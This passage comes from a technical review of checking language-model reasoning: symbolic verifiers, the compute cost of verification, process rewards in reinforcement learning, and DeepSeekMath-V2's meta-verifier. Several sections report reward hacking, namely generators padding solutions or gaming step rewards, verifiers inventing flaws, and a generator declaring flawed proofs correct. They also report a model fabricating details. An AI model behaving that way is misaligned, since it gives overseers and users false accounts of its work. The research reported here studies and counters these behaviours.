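Other systems translate the reasoning itself into formal logic. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SymDiag*, turn each step into the logic-programming language Prolog and ask whether the earlier premises could be true while the step's claim is false:

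$$\text{premises} \wedge \neg\,\text{claim}$$

If no case satisfies this formula, the step follows. If one does, it is a counterexample that the model can use to repair its reasoning. For example, a model might reason that all the March invoices are paid, this invoice is paid, and so it is from March. A paid invoice from April satisfies the premises but not the conclusion, which shows that the premises don't rule out other months.

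SymDiag scored 70.7 out of 100 (F1) at telling sound reasoning from unsound on 240 solutions that people had checked by hand. It did better than every other method in the comparison, including a panel of language-model judges, but it still made many errors even though the solver applies its rules exactly.

The solver receives only the Prolog translation of the model's reasoning, so a translation mistake can look like a reasoning mistake. Cui and colleagues therefore have the model translate every step in two ways and compare the results. If an apparent error disappears under a rewording that keeps the meaning, they count it as a translation error. Translation errors caused 20.1% of cases to fail before this audit and almost none after three rounds.

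Those were mainly syntax errors that made the Prolog invalid. A valid translation can still misstate the problem, and comparing two translations will not expose a mistake that both contain. In the algebra problem about a fraction equal to 2/5, the denominator is 3x − 7. If both translations had 3x + 7, the solver would reject the correct line 5x = 6x − 14 and accept 5x = 6x + 14, which leads to the wrong answer.

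## What checking costs when the model is used

A developer trains a verifier once but runs it for every answer. Each check adds computation and makes the user wait longer, and a larger verifier takes up more hardware alongside the generator. A method can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another.

A model with P parameters performs roughly 2P arithmetic operations per token, whether it is reading or writing. Reading is much faster, though, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished solution in one forward pass, while it has to write its own text one token at a time. An ordinary PRM only reads, so it adds little delay. A generative PRM also writes an analysis, which can be longer than the solution.

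In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of verifier on AIME problems. Writing 32 solutions with a 32-billion-parameter model took 2.0 × 10¹⁶ operations. A 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, which read the solutions but wrote no reasoning, added 2% to that. A 32-billion-parameter verifier that wrote out its reasoning added about 155%, 76 times as much as the smaller one. Most of that gap comes from size, since the larger verifier does about 21 times as much computation per token. The smaller one also processed less text, partly because it read only the final write-up and not the generator's long reasoning.

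### Counting calls and delays

Calls that don't depend on one another can run in parallel, given enough hardware. The wait depends mainly on the number of stages that have to follow one another:

| Method | What the models produce | Stages in sequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority voting | N solutions | 1 |
| Best-of-N with an ordinary PRM | N solutions, each read once | 2 |
| Best-of-N with V written checks per solution | N solutions and N × V analyses | 2 |
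| Step-level search over L steps | One or more candidates per step, each read by the PRM | At least 2L |
| Two rounds of self-correction | 5 responses | 5 |
| Two rounds of debate among three copies of a model | 9 responses | 3 |
| Chain-of-Verification, factor and revise | 1 + s + 2f responses | 5 |

Best-of-N multiplies the generator's computation by N. Lightman and colleagues generated up to 1,860 solutions per problem. Their PRM and generator were both built from GPT-4, so scoring a solution took about as much computation as generating it. Generating and scoring all 1,860 therefore took about as much computation as generating 3,700 solutions, although a user with enough hardware to run them in parallel would wait only slightly longer than for one.

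In step-level search, the generator has to wait for a verdict on each step before it starts the next. The search by Ma and colleagues also proposes its candidates one at a time. If half of them get a positive label and the limit is three per step, each step takes 1.75 candidates on average. Backtracking also discards steps that have already been generated and checked. Beam search proposes all the candidates for a step together, which usually takes more computation but less time.

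Dhuliawala and colleagues count the model calls in Chain-of-Verification: one for the draft, one per sentence to write the questions, one per fact to answer them and one per fact to compare the answer with the draft. A text with 8 sentences and 16 facts takes 1 + 8 + 16 + 16 = 41 calls. The formula has no separate term for writing the final text, which would bring the total to 42. In their worst-case comparison, ChatProtect, which looks for self-contradictions, would take 73 calls for the same text, and SelfCheckGPT would take 37.

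These counts overstate the difference in computation from a single draft, since a question about someone's birthplace needs only a short answer. But the model also has to process instructions and examples in every call. The wait is much shorter than for 41 calls made one after another, because the model can answer all 16 questions in parallel, then do the same for the 16 comparisons.

### Comparing methods at equal cost

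A method that uses nine responses should have to beat a majority vote over nine responses. Huang and colleagues applied this test to debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 answer a question, read one another's answers and respond again. A single response was correct on 76.7% of GSM8K questions.

| Responses | Debate | Majority voting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

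Debate was originally compared with a vote over three responses. It narrowly beats that vote here, but uses two or three times as many responses. The second round of debate added three responses and brought no improvement. Comparing the methods by number of responses also favours debate, because the model has to process the earlier responses when it generates the later ones.

Generative verifiers have a similar problem. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measured the cost of S solutions with V written checks each as

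$$C = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

where λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. With their fine-tuned verifiers λ was 2, so 32 checks raised the cost of each solution from 1 to 65. Four solutions checked this way cost as much as 260 unchecked ones. Counted by solutions alone, the verifier looked efficient, because it matched voting with a quarter as many. Counted by computation, it needed eight times as much to match voting:

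| Generator and test | Computation to match voting | Gain over voting's best result | Computation for that gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GPQA | | 2.5% | 256× |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | Nearly double | 256× |

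The gains are also uncertain. The MATH tests used 128 problems, so a 3.8% gain is about five problems. But voting with Llama-3.1-8B stopped improving at around 128 solutions, so any further computation has to go to something else. The verifier helped most on hard problems, where the relative improvement reached up to 30%. A fine-tuned verifier needed up to 16 times less computation than a prompted one to reach the same accuracy, so better verifiers could lower the break-even point considerably.

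Montgomery and colleagues agree that written checks are usually poor value, and propose combining votes with their small verifier instead. One version adds up the scores for each answer, as Snell and colleagues did. Another, called pessimistic verification, takes the average score for an answer and subtracts a penalty if few solutions support it:

$$\text{score}(a) = \bar r_a - \alpha\,\frac{\ln N}{n_a + 1}$$

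Here r̄ₐ is the average score of the solutions with answer a, nₐ is the number of those solutions, and α is 0.5. Suppose ten of 32 solutions share an answer and average 0.60, while a different answer appears once with a score of 0.95. The penalty lowers these scores to 0.44 and 0.08, so the system submits the more common answer.

On AIME 2025, voting over 32 solutions reached 66.6% accuracy, while choosing the solution with the highest score reached only 60.8%. Adding the scores reached 68.8%, and pessimistic verification reached 69.1%. The improvement over voting is modest, but it takes only 2% more computation. Written checks became the better choice once the computation budget exceeded what it takes to generate about 35 solutions.

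The paper's abstract reports a larger advantage over written checks, up to 15.3 points, but that was with a limit of 13.8 minutes per problem on one graphics processor. With a limit of 15.7 minutes, the advantage was 2.8 points.

Another way to save compute is to call the verifier only when the sampled answers disagree, as in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026). The system draws four samples in parallel and skips verification if they all agree, so it never checks a wrong answer that all four share. In the paper's test of adding votes on GSM8K, average accuracy was 85.1% with one sample, 84.7% with two, 87.9% with three and 88.5% with four.

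Checking is more worthwhile when an answer takes much longer to find than to confirm, which makes λ small. This is often true of agents that search the web. *FineVerify* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits each question into separate conditions and looks for evidence that a proposed answer meets them. With four searches per question, it raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 59.2% for a single search to 67.4%. Majority voting reached only 60.1%, because correct answers were often too rare to win the vote.

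The system stops early if an answer meets every condition, and it doesn't recheck repeated answers. Its tokens and web searches together cost only modestly more than those for voting. Similarly, in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025), a vote over eight searches reached 35.7% accuracy, and adding a verifier that made about 100 extra tool calls raised it to 45%.

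*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compared two ways of using tokens to check a single solution. At every token budget shown, breaking the solution down, proposing specific errors and then checking whether they were real caught more flawed solutions than repeatedly judging the whole solution. The token counts are approximate, and this measure does not show how many sound solutions each method rejected.

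### Dividing a budget between solutions and checks

Once a system pays for written checks, it has to decide how many solutions to draw and how often to check each one. Singhi and colleagues fitted power laws to the best choices for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH:

$$S \propto C^{0.57} \qquad\qquad V \propto C^{0.39}$$

With ten times the budget, the system should generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and run about 2.5 times as many checks on each. The number of solutions should grow faster because checking can't help if none of them is right.

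Iyengar doubts that any fixed rule works everywhere and proposes a planner, SPLIT. It starts from a pilot, usually 32 attempts at each of a set of problems with known answers. From these it estimates how difficulty varies, which problems different generators both fail, and how often the verifier makes each kind of error. It then predicts the success of every affordable combination of generators, samples and checks, and picks the best. Iyengar compared its choices on new problems with the best allocation in hindsight:

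| Rule | Largest loss, in percentage points | Where |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SPLIT | 0.8 | CodeContests |
| Always use the strongest model | 12.7 | MATH |
| The exponents of Singhi and colleagues, adapted | 12.0 | MATH |
| Always make nine judge calls | 3.8 | GPQA |
| Always make one judge call | 2.6 | GPQA |
| Always use the same pass mark | 2.6 | SWE-Bench Verified |

The two losses on MATH look worse than they are. At the smallest budgets, a single attempt by Llama-3-70B exceeds the whole budget, so a rule that allows only this model produces no answers. SPLIT draws three attempts from the 8-billion-parameter model and solves 36% of the problems. Nobody would follow the other rules that literally. Iyengar also had to adapt the exponents to a choice among several generators, which they were not meant for. In two other settings, the exponents did slightly better than SPLIT.

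The smaller losses on GPQA and SWE-Bench Verified are a more realistic warning. On SWE-Bench Verified, the verifier's best pass mark depended on the number of attempts. SPLIT used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more. Its success there depended on modelling how the verifier's accuracy varies between tasks, and a version without this lost 2.4 points. The comparison also leaves out the resources used in the pilot. That is reasonable only if the system will answer many similar questions.

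A simpler way to save is to stop at the first answer that passes, if the system would otherwise pick at random among the passing answers. On CodeContests, this cut spending by 5% to 25% with about the same success.

### How often to check the steps

Step-level search usually checks every line, but a line break is an arbitrary place to stop. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, found that over half of a PRM's scores moved by less than 1% of the score range across two steps. They therefore varied g, the number of steps between checks. At each check, their search keeps the best K paths, extends each by g − 1 steps without checking, and then writes M alternatives for the next step. For a solution with L steps,

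$$\text{steps written} = K(g - 1 + M)\,\frac{L}{g} \qquad\qquad \text{checks} = KM\,\frac{L}{g}$$

When K and M are both 4 and each solution has 12 steps, checking every step requires writing and checking 192 steps. Checking every third step requires writing 96 and checking 64, and reduces the number of pauses for the verifier from 12 to 4.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a strong generator for its size, checking every third step reached about 88% on MATH-500. Checking every step used four times the computation and reached 87.5%. But Llama-3.2-3B, which had no special training in mathematics, did best on the same problems with a check at every step. Apparently, a strong generator can write several good steps in a row, while a weak one needs correcting sooner. A 7-billion-parameter verifier used every second step did better than a 1.5-billion-parameter one used at every step when the computation budget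 was large, but worse when it was small.

Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi (2026), in *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling*, argue that frequent checks work better when the budget is large or the problem is hard. Chen and colleagues found nearly the opposite about budgets, with larger ones favouring less frequent checks. The newer work is hard to rely on. Krasniqi and colleagues write that step-level checking wins on both easy and hard problems at the larger budget, but in their own results it scored 87.4% on easy problems, below the 89.7% for checking only finished solutions. They also define difficulty as the chance of solving a problem, then treat higher values as harder. Their results on hard problems do favour step-level checks at both budgets, which fits the idea that difficulty matters.

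A program that needs little computation can also screen steps before the PRM scores them, as in *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026). If it rejects two of eight candidate steps, the PRM has to score only six. This reduces the computation used for verification, but not the computation used to generate the rejected steps.

### Whether more thinking reduces factual errors

A model can also spend extra computation on a longer chain of thought, without any separate check. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions they had to answer from memory. For most of the models, longer reasoning did not reliably raise accuracy or reduce errors. o4-mini's accuracy barely changed when it wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens. When GPT-5 mini went from about 300 tokens to 3,300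 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share of all questions it got wrong rose by over 15 percentage points.

Longer reasoning mostly changed how often the models answered. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer, 95% of its new errors on SimpleQA were on questions it had previously declined to answer. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors with longer reasoning, but 93% of the errors it avoided became refusals to answer, not correct answers. In one example, gpt-oss-20b first suggested, wrongly, that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then made up supporting details until it wrote that it was "fairly sure".

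Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. Extra thinking can only rearrange information that the model already has. If a question has m equally likely answers and the model holds I bits of information about the right one, then

$$P(\text{error}) \ge 1 - \frac{I + 1}{\log_2 m}$$

where declining to answer counts as an error. For a birthday, m is 365. A model that has learned nothing about the date must fail at least 88% of the time by this bound, however long it thinks, and a model with one bit of information at least 76%. The bound is loose, since a blind guess would actually fail 99.7% of the time. It also does not apply to facts that a model has learned but has trouble recalling.

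That exception matters because some thinking is much better than none. When GPT-5 went from almost no reasoning to about 480 tokens per question, its accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 20.1% to 41.4%, and its wrong answers fell from 24.5% to 14.9%. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that leading models can recall 10% to 20% of facts only by thinking.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why thinking helps with questions that need no reasoning. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought with "Let me think" repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a version of SimpleQA still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, so the extra computation helped even when the text had no content. The benefit peaked at around 2,000 tokens and then declined. Recalling related facts also helped. For example, the model named the tenth king of Nepal correctly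 after listing the others, but not when it answered directly.

However, false facts in the reasoning made a wrong answer more likely. On the same questions, 41.4% of chains with only correct facts led to the right answer, compared with 26.4% of chains with at least one false fact. Harder questions explain part of this difference, but some remained when the researchers compared chains for the same question. In a simulation, keeping only chains with correct facts raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. This is a small gain for checking every fact with a web search, since a system with search access could look up the answer itself.

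Longer thinking can also be more useful when the model has outside evidence. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, when GPT-5 mini used extra computation to search a collection of documents, its accuracy on difficult questions rose from 41.2% to 53.0% and its rate of wrong answers fell from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by over 10 points.

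### When the expense pays

If a check lowers the chance of a wrong answer by Δ, a wrong answer does harm worth H, and the check adds cost c, the check is worth buying when

$$\Delta \times H > c$$

If the best vote in the Llama-3.1-8B experiment costs one cent per question, the generative verifier costs $1.28. If the verifier's 3.8% gain means 3.8 more right answers per hundred questions, each additional right answer costs about $33. That is far too much for a homework question but little compared with the cost of a serious engineering mistake. The most expensive systems work on problems where nothing cheaper can check the answer. For example, DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes mathematical proofs, checks each of 64 proofs 64 times, for a total of 4,096 checks.

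Chain-of-Verification used much less compute for each error it removed, because the drafts contained so many errors. It removed about 3.8 unsupported facts from an average biography with roughly 40 extra calls, or about ten short calls per fact removed. If only one of the biography's 16 facts had been wrong, the same 40 calls could have removed at most one error. Checking therefore takes more compute per error removed as models improve, unless the system can identify which claims need checking.

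The value of a check also depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Zhao and colleagues found that taking a vote over 15 answers from GPT-5 mini, instead of using a single answer, reduced wrong answers by 8 percentage points, mainly because the model declined more often. That is 175 extra answers for each error avoided, with almost no gain in accuracy. The extra computation would be wasted in a quiz that doesn't penalise guessing, but it could be worthwhile for questions about drug doses, where a user who gets no answer can ask a pharmacist.

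For any fixed verifier, the precision ceiling limits how much extra attempts can help. If accepted answers would still be wrong too often for the intended use, the money should go to a better verifier, a source of evidence or a human expert.

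## Using step feedback as a reward in training

A developer can reward the generator for good steps during training so that it makes fewer errors unaided. This requires extra computation once, in training, rather than each time an answer is checked. Lightman and colleagues did not try using their PRM to train the generator in this way.

### How a step score reaches the tokens

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many practice answers and receives a reward for each. Training then makes the tokens in well-rewarded answers more likely and those in poorly rewarded answers less likely. An older algorithm, PPO, usually needs a second model to estimate how well the generator should have done. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, note that this second model is often about as large as the generator. GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese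 company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), avoids it by comparing several answers to the same problem. If answer i gets reward rᵢ, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose two of four answers are right and score 1, while the other two score 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. With outcome supervision, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training also makes a bad step in a right answer more likely.

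With process supervision, a PRM scores each step, and the reward arrives at the step's last token. One common rule credits each token with the sum of all the rewards from that point on, because a token can affect only what comes after it. A simpler rule gives each token only the reward for its own step. For a right answer with three steps, the second of them wrong, the rules give:

| Rule | Step 1 (right) | Step 2 (wrong) | Step 3 (right) |
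| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome only | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Rewards for this step and all later ones | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Reward for this step only | +1 | −1 | +1 |

A generator can exploit both step-level rules. Adding up positive rewards for good steps favors longer solutions. If each good step is worth 1, the first token of a ten-step solution can receive a total of 10, while that of a three-step solution can receive only 3. Rewarding each step separately avoids this, although a step that is true but useless then receives as much reward as the step that solves the problem.

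### Early results and DeepSeek's objections

The first experiments gave mixed results. In *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*, Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023) trained a generator with 1.3 billion parameters using two small reward models, both trained on PRM800K. One scored each step and the other predicted whether a whole solution contained a wrong step, so both relied on human judgements of reasoning rather than on final answers.

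The best step-based reward raised accuracy on GSM8K by 33%, but every step-based reward lowered accuracy on MATH. The whole-solution reward raised accuracy on MATH by about 18% but did not help on GSM8K. These are relative changes for a very weak model. If it had solved 5% of the roughly 500 MATH test questions before this training, an 18% gain would mean solving four or five more.

Pan and colleagues also combined the step scores of each solution into one reward, given at the last token, instead of rewarding each step. The version that did best on GSM8K used the highest step score, so a solution with one good step could get full credit even if its other steps were bad. That reward probably did not improve the reasoning itself.

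Step-by-step PPO with the automatic Math-Shepherd labels worked better, raising Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH.

DeepSeek nevertheless gave up on PRMs when it built its first major reasoning model. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its researchers gave three reasons:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling does not scale.
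- A learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, in which the generator finds ways to score well without reasoning well. Retraining the PRM to stop this takes more computation and complicates the training.

They agreed that PRMs were good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but found that in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit was small compared with the extra computation. They added that their failure did not show that the approach could not work.

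DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental version of DeepSeek-R1, earned rewards only for a correct final answer or program and for using the required format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, so step feedback is not necessary for large gains on problems with checkable answers. However, accuracy does not measure whether the steps were sound, and the method needs an answer or a set of tests to check against.

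The objection about reward hacking applies to learned reward models in general. DeepSeek also avoided learned outcome models for reasoning tasks. It did use learned rewards in one training stage to make the final model more helpful, but only for the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. Reward hacking resembles over-optimisation in best-of-N, except that training also changes the generator, which can learn to produce more of the answers that the reward model overrates.

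No one seems to have settled these objections by argument, but some later systems have found practical ways around them.

### Rewarding sentences that the source supports

Nie and colleagues chose a task on which steps are easier to define and check. They trained small models to answer questions about a supplied text, treating each sentence of the reasoning as a step. An existing hallucination detector, HHEM-2.1, checked whether the text supported each sentence. Before this training, nearly all of the smallest DeepSeek model's chains of thought about news articles contained unfaithful sentences.

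Their method, FaithRL, rewards the tokens of each sentence as follows:

| Final answer | Sentence in the reasoning | Reward for its tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Any | −1 |
| Right | Unsupported | −1 |
| Right | Supported and new | +1 |
| Right | Supported, but repeats an earlier sentence | 0.8 for the first repeat, falling to 0 |

The last row counters reward hacking. Without it, the models learned to write true sentences that added nothing. FaithRL compares each sentence with the most similar earlier one and, if the similarity is above 0.9, deducts 0.2 for each time the reasoning has returned to that earlier sentence. A separate penalty discourages repeated phrases. These penalties catch repetition, but a true, irrelevant sentence still earns the full reward the first time it appears.

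The table also shows that FaithRL only partly replaces outcome supervision, because if the final answer is wrong, even the well-supported sentences before the mistake get −1.

The other half of the method gives the model a better example to learn from. When the detector finds an unsupported sentence, the system keeps everything before it and has the model continue again from there. Training then compares the two versions. If their rewards are R for the original and R′ for the new version, the shared beginning receives the average, and the two endings differ from it by equal amounts:

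$$\text{shared part: } \frac{R+R'}{2} \qquad \text{new ending: } +\frac{R'-R}{2} \qquad \text{old ending: } -\frac{R'-R}{2}$$

If the original answer earns −1 and the new version +1, the part they share gets 0, the new ending gets +1 and the old ending gets −1. The original is thus penalized only from the point where the two versions diverge, even without a separate score for each sentence. FaithRL starts with half the usual number of answers, so the new versions do not increase the total number of samples.

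Nie and colleagues compared this with GRPO that rewarded only the final answer, and averaged the results over five sets of questions. They measured accuracy as an F1 score against the reference answer and used another language model to judge whether the answers were faithful.

| Model | Measure | Before training | Outcome only | FaithRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Accuracy | 44.9 | 38.7 | 62.3 |
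| | Faithful answers | 66.2% | 77.3% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Accuracy | 60.2 | 63.7 | 65.1 |
| | Faithful answers | 81.3% | 80.0% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy | 69.3 | 69.9 | 73.7 |
| | Faithful answers | 90.1% | 81.8% | 91.5% |

FaithRL did best in every row, with a large lead in accuracy on the DeepSeek model. Outcome-only training made this model less accurate, which is odd because it rewards right answers. The model may have fallen into repetitive loops and reached the 2,048-token response limit before finishing. The outcome-only baseline lacked FaithRL's penalty for repeated phrases, and removing that penalty from FaithRL lowered its accuracy from 62.3 to 54.7, so part of FaithRL's advantage may come from preventing loops.

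The experiments also suggest that the sentence rewards were not the main reason the answers became more faithful. With sentence rewards but no second attempts, 67.2% of the DeepSeek model's answers were faithful, barely more than before training and ten points fewer than with outcome-only rewards. Accuracy was still 54.3, well above the baseline.

The effect on the reasoning itself is more convincing. On the news questions, outcome-only training made the DeepSeek model's answers more faithful but its chains of thought less faithful. With FaithRL, the share of unsupported sentences fell from 21.0% to 7.5% in chains that led to right answers, and from 40.6% to 13.9% in other chains. The model that judged the sentences was not the one that supplied the rewards, so the improvement is unlikely to come only from exploiting the detector's errors.

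The better reasoning also carried over to harder questions. Nie and colleagues repeated their test with questions written to exploit the original model's misreadings. The DeepSeek model answered 40.5% of them faithfully before training, 52.9% after outcome-only training and 65.5% after FaithRL.

Training with FaithRL took no longer than training with ordinary GRPO. For Qwen3-1.7B, it needed 29 hours of GPU time instead of 36, because the model wrote about an eighth as many tokens. But all the models were small, and larger ones may respond differently or exploit the reward in other ways.

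### Training a model to question its own facts

A supplied text makes it possible to check each sentence, but a model answering from memory has nothing to compare its answer with. Altinisik and colleagues trained models to do something like Chain-of-Verification on their own. Their method, VeriFY, uses supervised training on examples and not reinforcement learning. Each example contains five stages:

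1. The model answers a trivia question.
2. A stronger model writes a question that tests the answer, for example by rephrasing the original question or asking about something the answer implies.
3. The model answers the new question without access to its first answer.
4. It answers the original question again, with the new question and answer in view.
5. The stronger model judges whether the first and second answers to the original question agree. If they do, the example ends with an answer, and otherwise with a refusal.

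After training, the model writes such a check itself before it replies. This takes extra tokens, but no further calls and no second model.

Some of the examples contain wrong answers, and ordinary training would teach the model to repeat them. VeriFY keeps the wrong answers in the text but excludes them from the training objective, so the model learns to react to them without learning to write them. The stricter of two versions also excludes everything before the last wrong answer.

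That version had these effects on questions from TriviaQA:

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Wrong answers removed for each right one lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.5% → 55.5% | 40.8% → 19.6% | 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1% → 61.1% | 32.2% → 10.5% | 3.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.0% → 74.7% | 22.0% → 10.0% | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9% → 75.8% | 14.8% → 9.7% | 1.2 |

The trade-off between removing wrong answers and losing right ones was least favourable for Llama-3.1-8B, which made the fewest errors to begin with. It was still better than with knowledge probing, a simpler method that trains a model to decline questions it previously got wrong. For Gemma-2-9B, knowledge probing removed slightly more wrong answers but cut right answers to 64.3%, so it removed about 1.2 wrong answers for each right one lost.

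Excluding wrong answers from training seems to help mainly by stopping models from declining to answer too often. Altinisik and colleagues present it as a way to avoid reinforcing hallucinations, but that explanation fits their results less well. For five of the eight models, training on the wrong answers as well led to fewer wrong answers than either version of the exclusion, though it always led to fewer right answers too.

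Like Chain-of-Verification, the method probably does little about errors that a model makes consistently. The researchers kept an example only if the check agreed with a right first answer or disagreed with a wrong one. When the check missed a false belief, they dropped the example, so the training data never showed that belief as an error to catch.

What a model learns is also specific to its own knowledge. After training on examples that Qwen2.5-7B had generated, Gemma-2-9B declined only 1.5% of the questions. One model's uncertain answers are probably a poor guide to what another model doesn't know.

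### Checking the verifier's criticisms

DeepSeek itself returned to learned verifiers in November 2025, ten months after R1, because it wanted a model that could write mathematical proofs. A proof often has no final answer that a program can check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, avoided the problem of defining a step by having the verifier read the whole proof, list any flaws it finds and give a single score:

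- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a sound argument with minor errors or missing details
- 0 for a fatal error or a serious gap

The researchers collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. They then trained the verifier to match the scores. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the reward is

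$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

Because this reward depends only on the score, the verifier can invent flaws without losing reward, as long as the score is correct. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because its last line assumes what the proof is meant to show. A verifier that gives it 0 earns the full reward even if it overlooks that line and reports a nonexistent error elsewhere. Outcome supervision has the same weakness, since it rewards bad reasoning that reaches a right answer.

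Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check the verifier's criticisms. Mathematicians graded the verifier's analyses on whether the flaws they described were real and justified the score, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those grades. The verifier's new reward was the old one multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade, so a correct score with an invented justification could receive no reward.

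On proofs kept out of training, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before. The rise shows that the training worked as intended. But the meta-verifier supplied both these quality grades and the reward, so grades from mathematicians would be better evidence that the criticisms had become more truthful.

### Rewarding honest self-assessment

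The verifier then supplied the reward for training a proof generator. At first, the generator tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them, which fits the poor record of intrinsic self-correction. Shao and colleagues responded by having the generator write an assessment after each proof and rewarding both:

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's own score, and m is the quality of its assessment. The reward is zero if the response has the wrong format. With a well-argued assessment (m = 1), the formula gives:

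| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator gets a higher reward for reporting that its proof failed than for claiming that the failed proof is correct, but fixing the proof brings a far higher reward than either. The generator therefore does best by looking for flaws and repairing them before it finishes.

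The reward measures honesty only as agreement with the verifier. If the verifier misses a flaw and gives a bad proof a 1, a generator that points out the flaw and scores itself 0 gets a reward of 0.76, while one that omits the flaw and scores itself 1 gets the full reward of 1. The incentive works only as long as the verifier is better than the generator at finding flaws.

This gets harder as the generator improves, because its remaining errors are more subtle. The researchers had the verifier analyse each new proof several times and checked every reported flaw through repeated meta-verification. A proof got a low score if meta-verification confirmed enough of the analyses giving that score, and a score of 1 if it confirmed none of the reported flaws. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely,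 and in spot checks its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

This partly addresses DeepSeek's own earlier objections. Automatic labels were good enough, at least for contest mathematics, and regular retraining made the verifier harder to exploit. But that retraining is the same extra work that had deterred the R1 team.

### Proofs that pass every check

The model still needed to check its proofs after training. For the hardest problems, it wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each one. It then paired each of the 64 proofs with the best average scores with eight of that proof's analyses, preferring those that reported flaws. It wrote one revised proof from each pair, making 512 per round. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds. If every revised proof also received 64 analyses, a full search would involve about half a million analyses for a single problem.

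Requiring a proof to pass all 64 checks is a sensible way to catch subtle errors. If each check has only a 10% chance of catching a flaw and the checks are independent, the flaw escapes all of them about 0.1% of the time. Checks by one model share its blind spots, though, so the real chance of missing a flaw is higher. The rule can also reject many sound proofs. If each check independently rejects 1% of sound proofs, 47% of them will fail at least one check.

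Mathematicians graded the proofs that scored highest. The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble* gives the exact scores on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

| Test | Result |
| --- | --- |
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved, a gold-medal result |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved and partial credit on another, also gold-medal level |
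| Putnam 2024, for North American undergraduates | 118 of 120 points (best human score: 90) |
| IMO-ProofBench, basic half | 99.0% |
| IMO-ProofBench, advanced half | 61.9% (Google's Gemini Deep Think: 65.7%) |

When the model failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its own proof. That may be more useful than the scores, because a user can then tell which proofs to trust.

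These results show that the whole system works, but they don't separate the effect of the training from that of the search. The model also did better than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro when each proof was written in a single attempt, on 91 problems about as hard as those in China's national high-school contest. That comparison is less reliable, since the verifier that scored the proofs had also supplied the model's reward in training.

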